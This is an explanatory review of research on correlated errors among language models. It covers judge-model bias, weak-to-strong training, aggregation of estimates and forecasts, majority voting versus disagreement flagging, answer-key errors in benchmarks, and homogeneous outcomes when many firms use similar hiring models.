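Shared errors distort evaluation when one model grades another. Suppose a judge model would answer 85 of 100 questions correctly and the model it grades answers 70 correctly. Both get 12 questions wrong, and they give the same wrong answer on seven of those. If the judge accepts all answers that match its own and rejects the rest, it accepts the 67 answers that both got right and the seven shared mistakes. It also rejects three correct answers to questions the judge would get wrong. The weaker model therefore scores 74 instead of 70.

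Kim and colleagues found that every judge on HELM overestimated models less accurate than itself, especially models from its own company, and underestimated models more accurate than itself. A ranking based on these judgments therefore makes the models look closer in ability than they are.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without showing the judges the correct solutions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across all the judges, the average correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. Accurate models tend to be more similar to good judges, so Goel and colleagues also controlled for accuracy. This reduced the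 correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it remained significant for every judge.

Differences between models can also be useful in training. In weak-to-strong training, a larger student model learns from a smaller teacher's labels and can become more accurate than the teacher. Goel and colleagues tested this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. On average, the student started at 75.1% accuracy, the teacher was 4.1 points better, and training raised the student's accuracy by 7.4 points. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their teachers. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy.

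Part of the gain came from drawing out abilities the student already had. To separate this from what the student learned from the teacher, Goel and colleagues trained a copy of the student on the true labels. On examples that the copy got wrong and the teacher got right, the weak-to-strong student was right 42% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge from the teacher. If the teacher and student had made the same mistakes, the student could not have learned anything of this kind from the teacher.

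### Errors in estimates and forecasts

With numerical answers, researchers can measure the size and direction of each model's error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used Fermi problems, which require a rough estimate of a quantity, such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 problems and measured the errors in powers of ten. They divided each error into a part that the model repeats on every attempt at the same problem and a part that varies between attempts.

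In the median model, the repeated part of the error accounted for 91% of the error variance. By the formula for the effective number of models, thirty answers from one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent answers. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the errors on each problem had been unbiased and independent, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

Using different models helped only a little. Single answers from two different models had an error correlation of 0.59, so thirty such answers are worth 1.65 independent ones. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as if drawn towards about two million. That shared tendency explained only 17% of the repeated error in the median model. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed it, the errors of different models on the same problems still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69.

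Groups of five copies of a model also read one another's answers and revised their own twice. The spread of the answers fell by 93%, but the repeated error stayed about the same. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies ended with the same number on at least half of the problems. An engineer who uses disagreement as a warning should therefore compare the answers before the models see each other's.

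Fortuna and Bertalanič tested fairly small models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and turned off extended reasoning. Larger models, or models allowed to reason longer, might behave differently.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested larger commercial models on forecasting. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which Spiro cites from earlier research.

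The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Both models' errors therefore include the same outcome, which alone produces a high correlation. If 40% of questions resolve to "yes" and two models give unrelated forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors still have a correlation of 0.86. Any two forecasters would share the outcomes too, but the human figures do not come from these questions.

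Other results in the study are better evidence of a shared error. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their Brier scores (average squared error) were between 0.16 and 0.18. The site's human community scored 0.08, so people were able to predict much of what the models missed.

### Model family

Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear sign that models from the same family share more errors than others, whereas Kim and colleagues found an effect of both company and architecture. The difference may be due to statistical power. Fortuna and Bertalanič compared 15 models, which make 105 pairs, few of them within one family. Kim and colleagues compared 349 models, which make more than 60,000 pairs, so they could easily detect an effect of a few points that the smaller study could easily miss.

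Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, also report that models cluster by capability rather than provider. Anthropic's Claude Opus answered more like Google's Gemini than like Claude Sonnet. But the clusters are based on how often models chose the same option, without correcting for accuracy, so strong models would cluster together even if their mistakes had nothing in common.

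The Chen study found that the errors of 15 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, were only slightly more correlated within a family (0.40) than between families (0.38). Together, the surveys suggest that choosing models from different companies removes some shared error but leaves most of it.

### Outvoted right answers

Manrique and colleagues gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, and a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 43 questions at least one model was right but the majority vote was wrong. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

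The vote also did badly because it counted every model equally. The weakest model was right on only 57.7% of questions, and five of the 15 scored below 70%. Chen took majority votes within every group of three from a set of 15 models, and on MMLU-Pro the vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the best model in the group. None of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested was significantly better than their most accurate single model.

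Fifteen models work better as a monitor that flags questions where they disagree than as voters. All of them were right on 95 of the Colombian questions and all were wrong on five. On the other 205, some were right and some wrong, so their answers differed. An engineer who accepted only unanimous answers would have been right on at least 95% of them, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, but a person would have had to answer about two thirds of the questions.

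The usual correlation between errors is a poor guide to which models to combine. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, tested pairs drawn from ten open-weight models on graduate-level science questions and on investigations of digital evidence. The usual correlation explained at most 9% of the variation in how much a weighted vote improved on the better model. An adjusted version, which divides the correlation by the highest value that the two accuracies allow, explained 67% on the science questions that Ali used to calibrate the method. In the earlier example of a 60% accurate model that fails on everything a 90% accurate one gets wrong, the usual correlation is only 0.41, but that is the highest value possible for those accuracies, so the adjusted correlation is 1.

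### Wrong answer keys, leaked questions and attractive options

Chen's study aimed to measure the all-fail rate directly, using 67 models from 21 providers. In the June 2026 version, every model failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 set, a rate of 5.2%. Estimates based on pairs of models predicted about 2%, and Chen used this gap as evidence against them.

The September update of *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026) withdrew this finding. An audit traced all 17 failures to errors in the evaluation. Of these, 16 were grading errors, with reference answers such as "x=5" that no response could match, and the other was an answer that had been cut short. The corrected all-fail rate is zero, and the accuracy of the best single model rose from 83.6% to 98.8%. Chen's proof that pairwise correlations cannot determine the all-fail rate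 still holds, but these mathematics problems are no longer an example of it in released models.

Two other results changed in the same way. Every model had appeared to fail the same five of 63 programming problems, but at least one model solved each of them once the checker accepted every correct output. Every model had also appeared to fail the same ten of 79 science questions when Chen removed the answer options, but most of those questions made no sense without the options. The only question in the audited tests that every model still got wrong was one of 124 from MMLU-Pro, and reviewers judged it ambiguous.

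Zero failures in 330 problems is still consistent with a true failure rate as high as 0.9%, at the 95% confidence level.

Wrong answer keys can also create the trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found. When a key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so these models all appear to make the same mistake. Suppose two models make unrelated errors on a ten-option test in which 2% of the keys are wrong. With perfect keys, they would give the same answer on 11% of the questions they both got wrong, and their CAPA would be zero. The table shows the results with the faulty keys.

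| True accuracy of both models | Same answer when the key marks both wrong | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 0.01 |
| 70% | 19% | 0.03 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.14 |

Accurate models make few real mistakes in common, so the faulty questions account for most of the mistakes they appear to share. Some of the rise in shared errors with capability may therefore come from errors in the tests. Wrong answer keys cannot explain the overall level of shared errors, though. The two models in Goel and colleagues' example were right on 41% and 51% of such questions, and at that accuracy a few wrong keys make little difference. Yet Kim and colleagues' average pair of models gave the same wrong answer on 42% of the questions both missed. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their own answer key and flagged possible errors in 5.5% of the problems. Removing those problems changed the models' common error by only 5.3%.

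Leaked questions, whose answers the models saw in training, raise some measures of correlated error but not others. If two models have memorized three quarters of a test and answer the rest independently with 60% accuracy each, both are 90% accurate overall and their kappa is 0.33, even though their mistakes are unrelated. The rate of matching wrong answers would not change, because it ignores questions that either model got right. Spiro treated a question as probably leaked if all three models answered it correctly with more than 95% certainty, and 27% of questions met this criterion. Excluding them changed the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78, so leaks did not produce the high figure.

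Attractive wrong options raise the matching rate. The chance level of one third on a four-option test assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly. If 70% of them fall on one tempting option and 15% on each of the other two, two unrelated models will match on 54% of their joint errors, not far below the 60% on HELM. Manrique and colleagues saw this effect when the right answer was an option such as "none of the above" and the models systematically chose a concrete, plausible alternative instead.

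A tempting wrong option is as dangerous for a monitor as a flaw in training, since the models agree on a wrong answer in either case. However, the cause affects the choice of remedy. A model with different training may choose the same wrong option, whereas an exact checker or a knowledgeable person may not.

### People whom every system rejects

When many organizations use similar models, shared errors can repeatedly affect the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated this with their résumé ratings. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest, and all firms were filling the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. With a different language model at each firm, about 20% got none, roughly as many as if five or six firms had chosen independently. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none.

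Some of this exclusion is correct, because every good model should reject applicants who suit the job poorly. A second simulation measured the quality of the decisions. Thirty firms each hired one of 60 applicants, and a smaller version used human ratings to identify the best applicants. The firms did worst at hiring the best candidates when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best with the newest model from each of five companies. These models were more correlated than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

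The applicants who were hired also fared better in one respect when the firms shared a model, because those the model favoured got several offers and could choose the firm they preferred. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to be hired when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model. The simulations used one set of 60 résumés and assumed that firms follow the ratings mechanically, so the numbers are illustrations, not estimates for real hiring.

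There is less evidence from systems in commercial use. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined deployed systems together in *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, which Kim and colleagues cite for the hypothesis that models with shared components produce correlated outputs. Audits more often cover one system at a time. A New York City law requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues point out that few researchers have studied correlations between algorithms or the effects of several firms using the same one.

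Separate audits cannot show how often all the systems fail on the same question. Manrique and colleagues cite an American study in which commercial legal research tools answered between 17% and 33% of questions wrongly. If one tool fails on 17% and another on 33%, they could fail together on anywhere from none of the questions to 17% of them. If their errors were independent, they would fail together on 5.6%. To find the true figure, an auditor has to put the same questions to both tools and keep the individual answers.

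### Causes and unfamiliar inputs

Surveys are also a poor way to find out why models share errors. Spiro suggests that commercial models learn from overlapping web text, that training on human feedback pushes them towards similar habits, and that they share the transformer architecture. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that similar training text, the design of the problems and errors in the answer key would all produce the correlations they measured. A regression on company names cannot separate these causes, because a company's models usually share data, architecture and training methods.

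Spiro offers slight evidence that the text is responsible. For questions resolved before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, human forecasters' errors varied across subjects in much the same way as the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may have inherited human biases from what people wrote. But the comparison covers only five subject categories, and the correlation was −0.28 for questions resolved after the release.

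Goel and colleagues state that establishing causes would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which remains an open problem. Developers could also train several models that differ only in their data, as researchers have done with small networks, but this would be expensive for models as large as those in these surveys.

The surveys also do not show how models behave on inputs where an intended rule and a proxy give different answers. Most of the questions come from standard tests, on which a shared proxy rule such as "grass means cow" would look like competence.

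A few of the Colombian questions go beyond the models' training. One concerns a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling that Manrique and colleagues believe came too late for the models to have learned, and only one of the fifteen models answered it correctly. The fourteen failures probably reflect missing information rather than a wrong rule, and a lawyer could have prevented them by supplying the ruling.

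Chen's science questions come closer to a test on changed inputs, because only their format changes and not their content. After the audit, 54 questions made sense without their answer options. Removing the options changed accuracy little, and the models failed on different questions, with no question that every model got wrong. When an answer counted as right only if all five judge models accepted it, every model got the same four questions wrong. Even the result with no shared failures is consistent with a shared failure rate of up to 5.4% at the 95% confidence level, because the sample is so small. Removing the options is also a much milder change than moving a coin that had always been at the end of the level.
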